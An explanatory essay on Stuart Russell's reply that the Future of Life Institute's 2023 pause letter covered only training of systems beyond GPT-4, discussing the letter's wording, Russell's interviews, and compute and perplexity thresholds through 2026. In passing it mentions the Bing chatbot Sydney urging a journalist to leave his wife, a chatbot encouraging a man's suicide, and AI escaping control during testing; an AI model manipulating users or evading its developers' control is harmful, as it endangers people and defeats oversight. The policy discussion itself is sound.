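# Stuart Russell's reply that the 2023 AI pause letter covered only systems beyond GPT-4

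## What did the letter ask for, and what was Russell's part in it?

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), asked AI companies to pause, for at least six months, the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4. GPT-4 was then the newest model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. FLI is a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI, nuclear weapons and biotechnology. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, advised FLI on the letter and signed it. Over the following weeks he defended it against critics who said that nobody can stop AI research. He replied that the letter did not ask for that and concerned only systems beyond GPT-4. Much of the support for his reply comes from the letter's wording, which some headlines that week misreported.

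### GPT-4 and how companies make such models

On 14 March 2023, OpenAI announced GPT-4, a large language model, which is a program that predicts the next word in a sequence. In the announcement, which Willison (2023) excerpted on his blog, OpenAI said the model was less capable than people in many real situations but showed "human-level performance on various professional and academic benchmarks". A commercial race was already under way. Semafor's *OpenAI releases GPT-4, a new version that ‘surpasses ChatGPT’* reported that Google and the Chinese firm Baidu had each announced work on a chatbot, and that Microsoft, which had invested billions in OpenAI, had put OpenAI's technology into its search engine, Bing.

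Researchers at Microsoft then published a paper titled *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. After testing GPT-4 for weeks, they reported that it could solve new and difficult problems in mathematics, coding, medicine, law and other fields without special prompting. "General intelligence" here means, roughly, the ability to learn quickly to do well at any task the human intellect can handle. Russell had mostly doubted that language models would lead to it. He told CNN (2023) that it was "a pretty shocking development" for researchers of that standing to see sparks of general intelligence. FLI cited the paper in the letter to support its statement that AI systems were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks".

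The order in which a company builds a model helps explain what FLI wanted stopped. The first stage is the training run, in which the company's computers repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers, or parameters, until it predicts text well. Russell asked CNN's readers to picture a chain-link fence with about a trillion tunable links, and 20 or 30 trillion words of text to tune them with (both figures are rough). The run's training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it takes, and researchers often use it as a proxy for how powerful the finished model will be. Next, people rate the model's answers, and the company uses the ratings to adjust the model further. Russell summed up this stage as "Good dog!" and "Bad dog!". The last stage is deployment, or release, when the company lets people use the model.

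GPT-4 was released long after it was trained. An OpenAI spokesperson told WIRED, for its report *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*, that the company had worked on the model's safety for more than six months after training it. A halt on training would therefore take effect much earlier in a model's development than a halt on deployment, which would still let a lab build GPT-4's successor in private. FLI asked for a halt on training, though Russell did not always distinguish between the two in interviews.

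The letter is dated 22 March, eight days after GPT-4 came out, but it seems to have become public a week later. *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, a notice from Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded, dates his signature to 29 March, and GBH (2023), the Boston broadcaster, reported the letter as new that day. An embargo probably explains the delay, since FLI later complained that the embargoed text had leaked onto social media.

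### The request, clause by clause

FLI based part of its argument on an earlier statement by OpenAI, which had said a time might come for outsiders to review new models before training began, and for the leading projects to agree to limit how fast their compute grew. FLI quoted this and replied, "We agree. That point is now." Both of OpenAI's suggestions were about training future models, as is the letter's main demand.

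FLI asked "all AI labs" to immediately pause "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4". The request did not cover GPT-4 itself, ChatGPT, or the many smaller models that companies and universities were training for other purposes. The version that first reached reporters added "including the currently-being-trained GPT-5" in parentheses. OpenAI told WIRED that it was not training GPT-5, and the final text does not include that phrase. The slip still shows that FLI had in mind OpenAI's next GPT model and whatever its rivals were building to match it.

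The letter calls for a pause of "at least 6 months", with no maximum length and no test for when it should end. It also says labs should develop powerful systems only once there is well-justified confidence that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable, and that this confidence must be greater for systems with larger potential effects. This condition has no time limit, so someone who took it strictly could keep the pause going for years. The letter defines narrowly what labs should stop doing but is much vaguer about how long they should stop, and Russell's reply to his critics addresses only the first point.

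FLI also wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors". It did not specify how the pause would be verified, as WIRED pointed out the day the letter was published. If the companies could not arrange a pause quickly, the letter said, governments "should step in and institute a moratorium", but it did not name the governments or a law they might use.

The letter asked the labs to use the pause to work with independent experts on shared safety protocols for designing and developing advanced AI, which outside experts would audit and oversee. Any system that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". That is the standard of proof in a criminal trial, and it is very demanding for software whose makers cannot explain how it works. FLI claims in a footnote that there is ample legal precedent for this standard, but its example, a principle from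 the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), is looser and requires only that AI systems "do not pose unreasonable safety risk". One prominent signatory, whom Gizmodo's *500 Top Technologists and Elon Musk Demand Immediate Pause of Advanced AI* did not name, admitted that the details of the outside review were still "very much a matter of discussion".

Alongside the pause FLI wanted developers to work with policymakers on longer-term rules, and here the list runs to seven items:

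- regulators dedicated to AI
- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- watermarks and similar means of telling real content from synthetic and of tracing leaked models
- auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for technical safety research
- institutions to cope with economic and political disruption

None of this depends on the six-month pause. FLI acknowledged in its FAQ that the work would "undoubtedly take longer", and hoped the pause would help build the political will for it. Three weeks after the letter's date, the Future of Life Institute published *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a paper for governments. Its recommendations, as listed in Stein-Perlman's *FLI report* (2023), follow the letter closely but go further in one respect. The letter had asked for large pools of computing power to be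 tracked, and the paper recommended that governments regulate access to computing power.

### What FLI left out of the pause

Russell's reply relies on the sentence directly after the letter's passage on safety protocols: "This does not mean a pause on AI development in general". FLI described the pause as a step back from a race towards "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities". A black-box model is one whose inner workings nobody can read, and emergent capabilities are abilities that appear, unplanned and unpredicted, as models grow.

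FLI's disclaimer that the pause would not apply to all AI development was almost certainly in the letter from the start, not added after the criticism began. The surviving PDF dates from 5 May, and the text had changed at least once. But Gizmodo's reporter worked from the early version, which mentioned GPT-5, when the letter had some 500 signatures. He or she already reported the limit and quoted the words about black-box models.

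The next paragraph of the letter supports this, because in it FLI called for research and development to shift towards making "today's powerful, state-of-the-art systems" more accurate, safe, interpretable and robust, among other things. That meant more work on GPT-4 and similar systems. A researcher who spent the six months studying why GPT-4 makes things up would have been following the letter's recommendation.

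The Future of Life Institute (FLI) explained the scope of the pause on 31 March in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The pause did not mean a ban on all AI research and development, or on the use of systems already on the market. It concerned "a very small pool of actors who possess this capability". So although the letter addresses all AI labs, the pause would have affected only the few that could train a system more powerful than GPT-4. The FAQ also has "larger than GPT-4" where the letter has "more powerful". These are different criteria, and the choice between them could change which systems the pause covered. FLI cautioned that its answers did not necessarily reflect the views of the signatories, so the FAQ is good evidence of what FLI meant but weaker evidence of what the signatories thought they were signing.

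Press coverage helps explain why readers got a different impression. WIRED wrote in its headline that the signatories wanted a pause "on ChatGPT", which the letter did not cover. Fortune (2023) wrote of a moratorium on "the development of advanced A.I. systems", which is closer but omits that the pause applied only to training, and only to systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter's own rhetoric may also have contributed. In it, FLI asked whether we should "risk loss of control of our civilization" and listed human cloning and eugenics among the technologies that society had already paused, examples that suggest something broader than a six-month pause at a few companies.

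### Who wrote it, who signed it, and where Russell stood

Russell was an obvious person for FLI to ask. He and Peter Norvig wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook, which more than 1,500 universities in 135 countries have used (Bennett School, *Stuart Russell*). He also founded Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (World Economic Forum, *Stuart Russell*), and for about a decade had worked on how people can keep control of machines more capable than themselves, and keep it "forever", as he put it to CNN. He proposes building machines that have to find out what people want instead of starting with a fixed objective, and he thought this would require the field to redo much of its theory. FLI cited his book on the subject, *Human Compatible* (2019), in the letter's notes. He had also worked with the institute on an earlier open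 letter, about autonomous weapons, which he and Toby Walsh announced in 2015 and FLI helped to organise (Tegmark, *Open letter on AI weapons*, 2015).

According to FLI's FAQ, the institute's staff composed the 2023 letter "in consultation with AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell" and the heads of several non-profits. The other signatories took no part and learned of the letter only when FLI asked them to sign. Two months later, Russell told CNN that he "wasn't involved in writing" it. It seems most likely that he commented on a draft without writing any of it, which would fit both accounts, though neither he nor FLI has said which passages, if any, his advice changed. He went on to tell CNN what he thought the underlying concern was, speaking as a sympathetic reader would rather than as the letter's author. His account of the letter's scope deserves more weight than an ordinary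 signatory's, but it is not an official interpretation.

Fortune counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had 27,565 by 5 May. By September there were more than 30,000, according to FLI's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023). Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari got most of the attention. The list was unreliable early on because pranksters added people who had never signed. Genuine signatories had differing views. Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, told WIRED that he did not agree with everything in the letter and was not personally worried about existential dangers, but wanted some experience with the current models before companies raced to build the next ones. Ken Holstein of Carnegie Mellon University signed, then asked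 FLI to remove his name a day later.

Russell's own reason for backing the letter was the race between AI companies. He told Gizmodo that they were already saying they would not stop building more powerful systems, whatever the risk, and that humans could lose control over their future much as gorillas have lost control of theirs to us. He said disinformation was already a worry with GPT-4 and its competitors, but the next generation could bring graver dangers. He also told the World Economic Forum's podcast that regulation needed time to catch up, and that he was "not too concerned at the moment about GPT-4 going rogue". These remarks give some reason to draw the line at GPT-4, if that model is tolerable and the next one might not be.

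Russell made his case at greater length in the Guardian on 2 April. According to his research centre's notice of the article, the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *AI has much to offer humanity. It could also wreak terrible harm* (2023), he concluded by demanding that governments step in if the big technology firms refuse to see the risks. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who leads FLI, described a more modest aim that September in an interview with Albergotti, *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* (2023). He said he had never expected an immediate pause and mainly wanted people to feel safe discussing whether to slow down. That may be why the letter contains so little detail on how a pause would work. He agreed with Russell about the letter's scope, saying "We didn't call for a pause on everything."

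Russell thought that people had begun to pay attention. For FLI's statement six months after the letter, he returned to a story he had made up out of frustration with the field, in which an alien civilisation emails humanity to announce its arrival and gets an out-of-office reply. He wrote that after the letter, humanity and its governments had come back to the office and "finally, read the email from the aliens".

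## How did Russell answer the charge that the letter would stop AI research?

People who say "you can't stop AI research" may mean that the letter asks for too much, because AI research is a vast and mostly harmless activity that nobody should halt. Or they may mean that nobody could bring about or enforce a pause, because the labs would ignore the request or somebody else would carry on (the feasibility objection). A person could easily believe one of these and not the other. Russell's answer that the pause covers only systems more powerful than GPT-4 (the scope reply) directly addresses the first objection but only partly answers the second.

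### What he told interviewers

Russell explained in pieces, over several interviews, that the letter covered only systems beyond GPT-4. He came closest to a full version on Radio Davos, the World Economic Forum's podcast. Its host, Robin Pomeroy, interviewed him at a summit in San Francisco in spring 2023 and broadcast the conversation that August. When Pomeroy asked why he had signed, Russell first complained of "a lot of misunderstanding about the letter" and said that some people thought "it bans AI research and so on". He said that a powerful technology had arrived before the rules for it, and that "still more powerful models" should wait while governments caught up. He didn't name GPT-4 there, but in spring 2023 "still more powerful models" meant roughly the same thing as systems beyond GPT-4.

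Russell's correction that the letter covered only systems beyond GPT-4 did not spread widely. *What the letter demanding to pause AI experiments is really about* (Michaelsen, 2023), published by 30 May, pointed readers to a World Economic Forum interview with Russell but described the letter as calling for a "6-month pause in the development of AI systems". Sharma (2025) used the same phrase to introduce Russell's complaint about being misunderstood.

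He had made a similar point on 11 April. According to Business Today's *AI guru Prof Stuart Russell explains why he signed a letter*, he was not asking for the AI revolution to stop, only for control over AI that might exceed human abilities. The Indian magazine was paraphrasing him, so this is weak evidence of his exact wording. At the end of May, CNN asked him whether the right regulations could stop AI from becoming more intelligent than humans. He replied that "the goal is not to stop it". He wanted governments to enforce design constraints that would keep AI controllable as it grew more powerful.

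In the same interview, Russell distinguished AI as a discipline from its products. He said large language models are a product of AI, much as mobile phones are a product of physics. He was talking about muddled press coverage and did not apply the comparison to the letter, but it fits his reply that the letter covered only systems beyond GPT-4. By that comparison, pausing work on those systems would not stop AI research, just as physics would not stop if a company stopped making larger phones.

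The feasibility objection came up most plainly on American radio, in Science Friday's *An Open Letter Asks AI Researchers To Reconsider Responsibilities* (2023), broadcast on 7 April. Ira Flatow asked whether it was already too late and whether researchers would listen and pause. Russell responded by citing a 2008 warning from Paul Berg, not by saying that the letter was narrow. Berg was an organiser of the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists drew up voluntary guidelines for genetic engineering. He had written that it is too late once commercial interests dominate the conversation.

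This is an odd lesson for Russell to choose, because Microsoft had already put billions into OpenAI. Taken literally, it supports Flatow's doubt. Russell probably meant it as a reason to hurry and to look to governments, since he went on to say that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had foreseen that governments might one day need to intervene.

The scope reply could have helped Russell somewhat with Flatow's question. If only a handful of companies can train a system beyond GPT-4, only those companies have to agree to stop, and a government has few firms to watch. But they are also the firms with the most money at stake, and exempting thousands of researchers who weren't building such systems does not make the leading labs more willing to stop. Russell needed other arguments for that, and he had some about China and about technologies that governments already regulate. The feasibility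 objection also looks less certain now than it did in 2023. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports an allegation, which few critics would have expected in 2023, that leading labs broke antitrust law by agreeing to coordinate a slowdown.

### Why he thought the next models should wait

Russell's case for the pause starts from the claim that we, including the people who build them, do not understand how these systems work. He made it in Business Today's *We do not understand how these systems work*, an interview from 15 May. When CNN asked whether companies should have to be more open about their models, he replied that it wouldn't matter, because they could publish all trillion parameters and still be unable to explain what the model was doing.

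Russell gave reasons to take this ignorance seriously. He told Business Today in April that a language model asked for a mathematical proof in the form of a Shakespearean sonnet can produce something well beyond its training text, though one might expect it to mix and match conversations from that text. He also suspected that models acquire goals. People write to win office or to persuade somebody to marry them, and a program that learns to imitate such writing may pick up something like the purpose behind it. His example for the World Economic Forum was Sydney, the Microsoft Bing chatbot, which kept urging the journalist Kevin Roose to leave his wife while Roose was asking for advice on buying a rake. Russell admitted that other explanations were possible. One strange conversation is weak evidence for goals, but his case for caution requires only that the developers cannot rule them out.

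Russell also had a low opinion of the companies' method of correcting bad behaviour, in which people rate the model's answers. OpenAI had announced that GPT-4 did forbidden things, such as explaining how to make chemical weapons, 29% less often than its predecessor. Russell told Science Friday that this was "still a very long way from perfect". He mentioned a report from Belgium of a man who had killed himself after a chatbot encouraged him. On the radio programme On Point, according to CITRIS's *Can AI can be regulated?*, he warned of systems that deliver propaganda through conversation and adjust their tactics to a person's responses.

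Russell therefore concluded that a company should have to show that a new model is safe before releasing it to the public, rather than others having to show that it is dangerous. He told the World Economic Forum that companies have no excuse for failing to do so even if this is very hard, just as a nuclear plant operator would have no excuse for finding it difficult to stop the plant exploding.

Russell's favourite comparison was with aircraft. If you can't build an aeroplane that stays in the sky, he told Business Today, "you don't get to put passengers on it". He also told CNN that aeroplanes go faster than people, and that manufacturers may make them as fast as they like so long as they are safe. The comparison answers the suspicion that he opposes powerful AI in itself, but it describes the effect of the rule less well. Aircraft engineers know why aeroplanes fly, and regulators know what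 to test, whereas Russell told CNN that there is "no way to show that large language models and their descendants are safe". If he is right, a rule requiring proof of safety would keep every new large language model off the market until somebody found a way to understand them or built a different kind of system.

The same reasoning also applies to models that had already been released. Russell had been advising the drafters of the European Union's AI Act, and he told Business Today that systems like ChatGPT would probably not be legal under it for any high-stakes use. FLI's letter did not cover ChatGPT or GPT-4, but Russell's argument that nobody understands these systems gives no reason to exempt them, because nobody understood those two either. The distinction between GPT-4 and its successors rests instead on his judgement about how much harm each could do, which is much more open to dispute.

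### A pause on training or a pause on release?

In the letter, the Future of Life Institute asked labs to pause training. Russell more often described a pause on deployment.

| Date in 2023 | Interview | What the pause would apply to |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Science Friday | Precautions "before you get to deploy a system" |
| 11 April | Business Today | "the deployment of large language models" (the magazine's words) |
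| Spring, broadcast in August | World Economic Forum | "the development and release of still more powerful models" |
| 15 May | Business Today | "the deployment" of models more powerful than those already released |
| 31 May | CNN | "training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" |

Only the description he gave CNN matches the letter. A halt on release is a much weaker demand, since a lab could still train GPT-4's successor and use it internally. Such a halt might not even have delayed a release. OpenAI had taken more than six months to release GPT-4 after training it, so a lab that finished a training run in March 2023 and followed the same timetable would have complied with a six-month halt on release without changing its plans.

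The kind of halt that makes sense depends on the danger. Disinformation and bad medical advice do harm when people use a system, so a halt on release would prevent it. A halt on release would not be enough to prevent loss of control, because a system might escape control while its developers are still testing it. Russell worried about both dangers and used a different comparison for each. His aeroplane comparison favours a halt on release, since manufacturers build and fly prototypes before they carry passengers. When Pomeroy asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), Russell said that building it without a means of control would be like generating nuclear power with "uncontained explosions". That comparison favours a halt on training, because such a plant would be dangerous as soon as it ran, even if it sold no electricity.

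The looser wording made the letter easier to defend, since anyone can see a release, whereas a training run happens out of sight in a data centre. Russell also told Science Friday that the major governments had arguably endorsed the petition already, because they had ratified OECD principles that require developers to show a system poses no undue risk before deploying it. That argument supports a pause on release, but not the pause on training that FLI had requested.

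It seems unlikely that Russell was trying to mislead anyone. The permanent rule he wanted is about release, and he probably described the pause in the same terms out of habit. He could be just as loose about what counted as a pause. When Pomeroy observed that there hadn't been one, Russell said this was "up for debate" and mentioned new Chinese rules that might force language models off the market and Altman's statement that OpenAI would not be training GPT-5.

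When Business Today asked Russell in May whether a six-month pause would do, he replied that "six months is not enough", because he wanted guidelines that a system has to satisfy. This is consistent with the letter, where FLI wrote "at least 6 months". His reply about scope limited which systems must wait, but he expected those systems to wait until they could meet a standard, so the request as a whole was not modest.

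### "Stop doing the research"

In May 2023 Russell also told The Times that those without an answer to the control problem should "stop doing the research". The control problem is his name for the subject he has worked on for the past decade, how people can keep power over more capable machines. The remark seems to conflict with the complaint he had just made that people thought the letter banned AI research.

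On a sympathetic reading, "the research" in Russell's Times remark means work towards systems that nobody could control, which is also the target of his reply about the letter's scope. He had told Pomeroy much the same, that companies should not pursue AGI "unless they already have a solution" for keeping control of it. He plainly didn't want all AI research to end. *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2023) reproduces his written testimony from July, in which he introduces himself as "primarily an AI researcher". He cited estimates to CNN that fewer than 100 people were working on the kind of AI he proposes, while tens of billions of dollars went into the usual approach. He was asking for more research on the former and less on the latter.

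The remark is still much broader than the letter. It applies to research rather than training runs, and it has no GPT-4 threshold or time limit. Russell said nobody had yet solved the control problem, so nobody working towards general-purpose intelligent systems could claim to be exempt. That work involved a substantial part of the field, since he told CNN that creating such systems was AI's longstanding problem and that most researchers thought language models were part of the solution.

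Russell told Pomeroy that many people were trying to give language models the ability to plan ahead, perhaps by coupling a model to another copy of itself. A researcher could do that with GPT-4 or a weaker model, without training a larger one, and the letter would not have applied. Yet this is the sort of work that could lead to AGI before anyone knows how to control it, and on a natural reading, Russell told The Times that it should stop.

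The sympathetic reading is very probably what Russell meant, but even on that reading he wanted to stop more than FLI asked labs to stop. Critics were wrong to say that the letter would halt AI research, though they would have had a point if they had said that Russell himself wanted to halt a substantial part of that research.

### The same reply in 2025, and the courtroom in 2026

In October 2025, FLI released the Statement on Superintelligence, which Russell also supported. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* describes it as a call to halt work on superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and control it, and until the public strongly supports building it. Superintelligent here means able to outthink humans at nearly every cognitive task. Russell said the statement was not "a ban or even a moratorium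 in the usual sense" but a "proposal to require adequate safety measures".

Russell had corrected people in 2023 about which systems the pause covered, but now he was correcting them about what kind of demand was being made, which is a harder case to make. People don't call a requirement for drug trials a ban on medicines, and he could fairly say that a safety condition on superintelligence is no different. But regulators know how to run a drug trial, and there is no accepted test of whether people could control a superintelligent machine. Until somebody devises one, the condition works as a ban, which may be why he added "in the usual sense". He also left out the need for public support, which is a matter of consent and which a developer could fail to get even after satisfying every safety requirement.

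The Decoder's article called the statement a ban in its first sentence, though it also quoted Russell's denial. No critic in the article answers him directly. The harshest criticism comes from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who called it "intellectually dishonest" to warn of AGI while building it. LeCun was talking about Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and his criticism doesn't bear on Russell's claim about what the statement demands.

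On 4 May 2026 Russell testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its non-profit mission. SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI’s Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial* reports that Musk's lawyers paid Russell $5,000 an hour as an expert witness, and that the judge had told both sides the trial was not about AI's safety risks. Russell told the court that whichever company developed AGI first "would have a very big advantage". The feasibility objection rests on similar reasoning, since a company that believes this has good reason not to be the one that pauses.

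Reporters were still describing the letter more broadly than Russell had. eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s ‘Tension’ Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* (2026) describes it as a call for a pause "in advanced AI development". The Decoder had earlier described a pause on "advanced AI research", which is even closer to the description Russell rejected in 2023. Neither outlet mentioned GPT-4.

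## Could anyone have said which systems were more powerful than GPT-4?

Russell's reply that the pause covered only systems beyond GPT-4 doesn't help much if a lab can't tell whether its next model is one of them. FLI could have defined a usable threshold for six months in 2023, though it didn't. Keeping that threshold meaningful for several years would have been much harder.

### Three versions of the line

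FLI's letter called for a pause on training systems "more powerful than GPT-4". Power in this sense means what a finished model can do, which a lab finds out by testing the model after training. A lab that wanted to comply would therefore have had to guess, before training a model, whether it would be more powerful than GPT-4.

The first answer in FLI's FAQ uses the word "larger", which is easier to apply than "more powerful" because engineers choose the number of parameters before training starts. But size alone is a poor guide to how powerful a model is, since a small model trained on a lot of text can outperform a larger one trained on less.

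Later in the FAQ, the Future of Life Institute itself raised the objection that "we don't even know what 'more powerful than GPT-4' means". It answered that most researchers considered the total computation in a training run a good proxy for power, and that a pause could apply to runs above some threshold, but it gave no figure.

OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size or training compute, so FLI and other outsiders had only estimates. A Google team that wanted to observe the pause could have calculated the compute for its own planned training run, but could not have determined whether it exceeded GPT-4's.

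Sam Altman complained about this vagueness in April 2023, speaking by video at an MIT event. According to Newsio's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman addresses letter from Musk and other tech leaders* (2023), he agreed with parts of the letter but said it was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". He had a point, but OpenAI was withholding the numbers that would have supplied some of that nuance. At the end of May he signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Fortune (2023) observed that the statement was 22 words long and hardly more nuanced than the letter.

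Other critics objected to where FLI set the threshold. In *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, Spinellis argued that FLI had set it exactly at OpenAI's position, so that rivals, including some that employed signatories, could keep improving their models until they caught up. He wrote that if FLI had really wanted to minimise the risk, it could have set the threshold much lower and included many more companies. That is fair, but a lower threshold would also have weakened Russell's reply, because the pause would have been closer to the general halt that he said nobody was asking for.

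The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was spending that year at OpenAI working on the theory of AI safety, put four questions to the signatories in *If AI scaling is to be shut down*. They included why the pause should last six months and how anyone would know when it was safe to resume. His last question bears on why the line was at GPT-4, though he didn't ask that directly. Some signatories had been mocking GPT models as unimpressive, so Aaronson asked whether GPT-5 shouldn't be safer if GPT-4 is dangerous because it is too stupid. On that view, a pause on more powerful systems would hold back the safer ones. The objection doesn't apply to Russell, who thought the danger grew with capability.

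A friend of Aaronson's had signed the letter for a more modest reason. Academics had written papers about the safety of ChatGPT that became obsolete within months, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and he didn't want GPT-5 to do the same to the next batch. He drew the line at whichever model was newest, which didn't require measuring how powerful a system was.

### Counting the computation

Researchers estimate training compute with a short formula:

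compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the pieces of text a model processes, mostly short words and parts of words. The 6 is roughly the number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model processes a token, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter.

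Suppose a lab plans to train a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The run would take 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI models, estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25. The planned run would use 1.8 times as much, so a limit set at GPT-4's compute would prohibit it. But many outsiders believe that GPT-4 has more than a trillion parameters. If they are right, the planned model is less than half GPT-4's size, and a pause on "larger" models would allow it.

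The comparison is also sensitive to errors in Epoch's estimate. If GPT-4 used twice as much compute as Epoch estimates, the planned run would fall below the line. Altman was right that the letter was vague, but FLI could have fixed this in one sentence by setting the threshold at a round number, say 10^25 FLOP, and leaving GPT-4 out of the definition. Every lab knows its own compute, and in the spring of 2023 very few were close to that figure.

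### How a fixed line drifts

A compute threshold becomes a less accurate measure of a system's power as methods improve. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. At that rate, after a six-month pause, a lab using the same compute as GPT-4 could reach a level of performance that would have required about 1.7 times as much compute (2^(6/8)) before the pause. The plausible range puts that multiple between 1.3 and 2.3.

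This is tolerable for six months. GPT-4 took something like 70 times the compute of GPT-3, its 2020 predecessor, so a 1.7-fold gain is a small part of a generation. But the gain becomes too large over a longer period. If the same rate had held from March 2023 to December 2026, a run at GPT-4's compute would now match a March 2023 run with nearly 50 times as much, which is most of the increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

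A halving time of eight months may also be too slow for 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5 and found that the models' errors in predicting text had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Larger training runs could explain part of this, so the figure doesn't convert directly into a new halving time. But an employee of METR, which published the analysis, thinks efficiency accounts for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research (quoted by the blogger thezvi, 2026, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

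The formula also covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Labs have since made large gains from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems, such as in mathematics or coding, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. They have also made gains by letting models reason at length before answering. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

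A longer comparison poses an even bigger problem for a fixed threshold. thezvi points out that, by OpenAI's own measurements, pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. If FLI had based its threshold on the quality of pretraining, OpenAI could have built something close to GPT-5.2 while barely crossing it. Under the letter's actual wording, GPT-5.2 is plainly more powerful than GPT-4 and would have had to wait. The choice of wording mattered a great deal by 2025, but hardly at all in March 2023, when either version would have covered much the same few projects.

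### Lines in law

Lawmakers adopted compute thresholds anyway. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The developer must assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. It can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can add models below the threshold. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, about five times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. That total includes compute for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which addresses part of the problem that o3 illustrates.

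The arguments for compute thresholds are mostly practical. A lab can calculate a training run's compute in advance from the number of chips and how long they will run, and an inspector can check the figure without having to define intelligence. Governments can also track chips, which matters if they don't trust each other. But a threshold that identifies the most dangerous models this year will in a few years miss some that are just as capable and include others that have become ordinary.

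A threshold can tolerate much of this imprecision if it only selects models for closer review. A developer that the EU's threshold catches by mistake has extra paperwork and can appeal. Under FLI's pause, a lab wrongly judged to be over the threshold would have had to stop training, which is much more serious. The laws support Russell by showing that legislators can define and apply a compute threshold, but they are weaker evidence that such a threshold is precise enough to decide who may train at all.

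The small group of developers that FLI had in mind in 2023 has also grown. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 FLOP, from a dozen developers, and the total must be considerably higher now. A pause at GPT-4's level would therefore affect far more companies today than the pause Russell defended.

### Perplexity, the 2026 candidate

In November 2026 OpenAI published a figure that shows where GPT-4 stands. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that labs should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. He thinks most modern AI techniques harness the intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a program to predict a very large body of data.

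Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, with lower values being better. For each token in a test text, researchers take the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities is the log-perplexity, also called the loss, and exponentiating the loss gives the perplexity. A model that always splits its probability equally among four tokens, one of them correct, has a perplexity of 4.

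OpenAI tested its models on parts of its own codebase that it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026). If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as researchers usually do, GPT-4's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among about 2.5 equally likely tokens. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports scores below 0.8 for the newest models.

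Perplexity has a clear advantage over compute as a threshold because it accounts for more efficient pretraining. When a lab finds a way to pretrain a better model with the same compute, the model's perplexity score improves too. But models with the same perplexity can still become more capable through changes made after pretraining. Ivanov measured this effect in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, using reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose about half as fast as they did at the frontier of such models (95% interval 35% to 75%). He isn't sure the result applies to the leading labs' private models. If it does, a cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

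It is also hard to know where to put the cap. A model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long called for AI development to stop, said nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between about 0.68 and 0.70, though the scores don't show what those abilities will be or how dangerous they will be.

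On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made the idea company policy. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they still called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", but they wanted labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed people. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ" but did not say where the first limit should be or who would check it. Altman had faulted FLI in 2023 for lacking nuance about where to pause, but FLI had at least named a model, even though it had no way to measure others against it.

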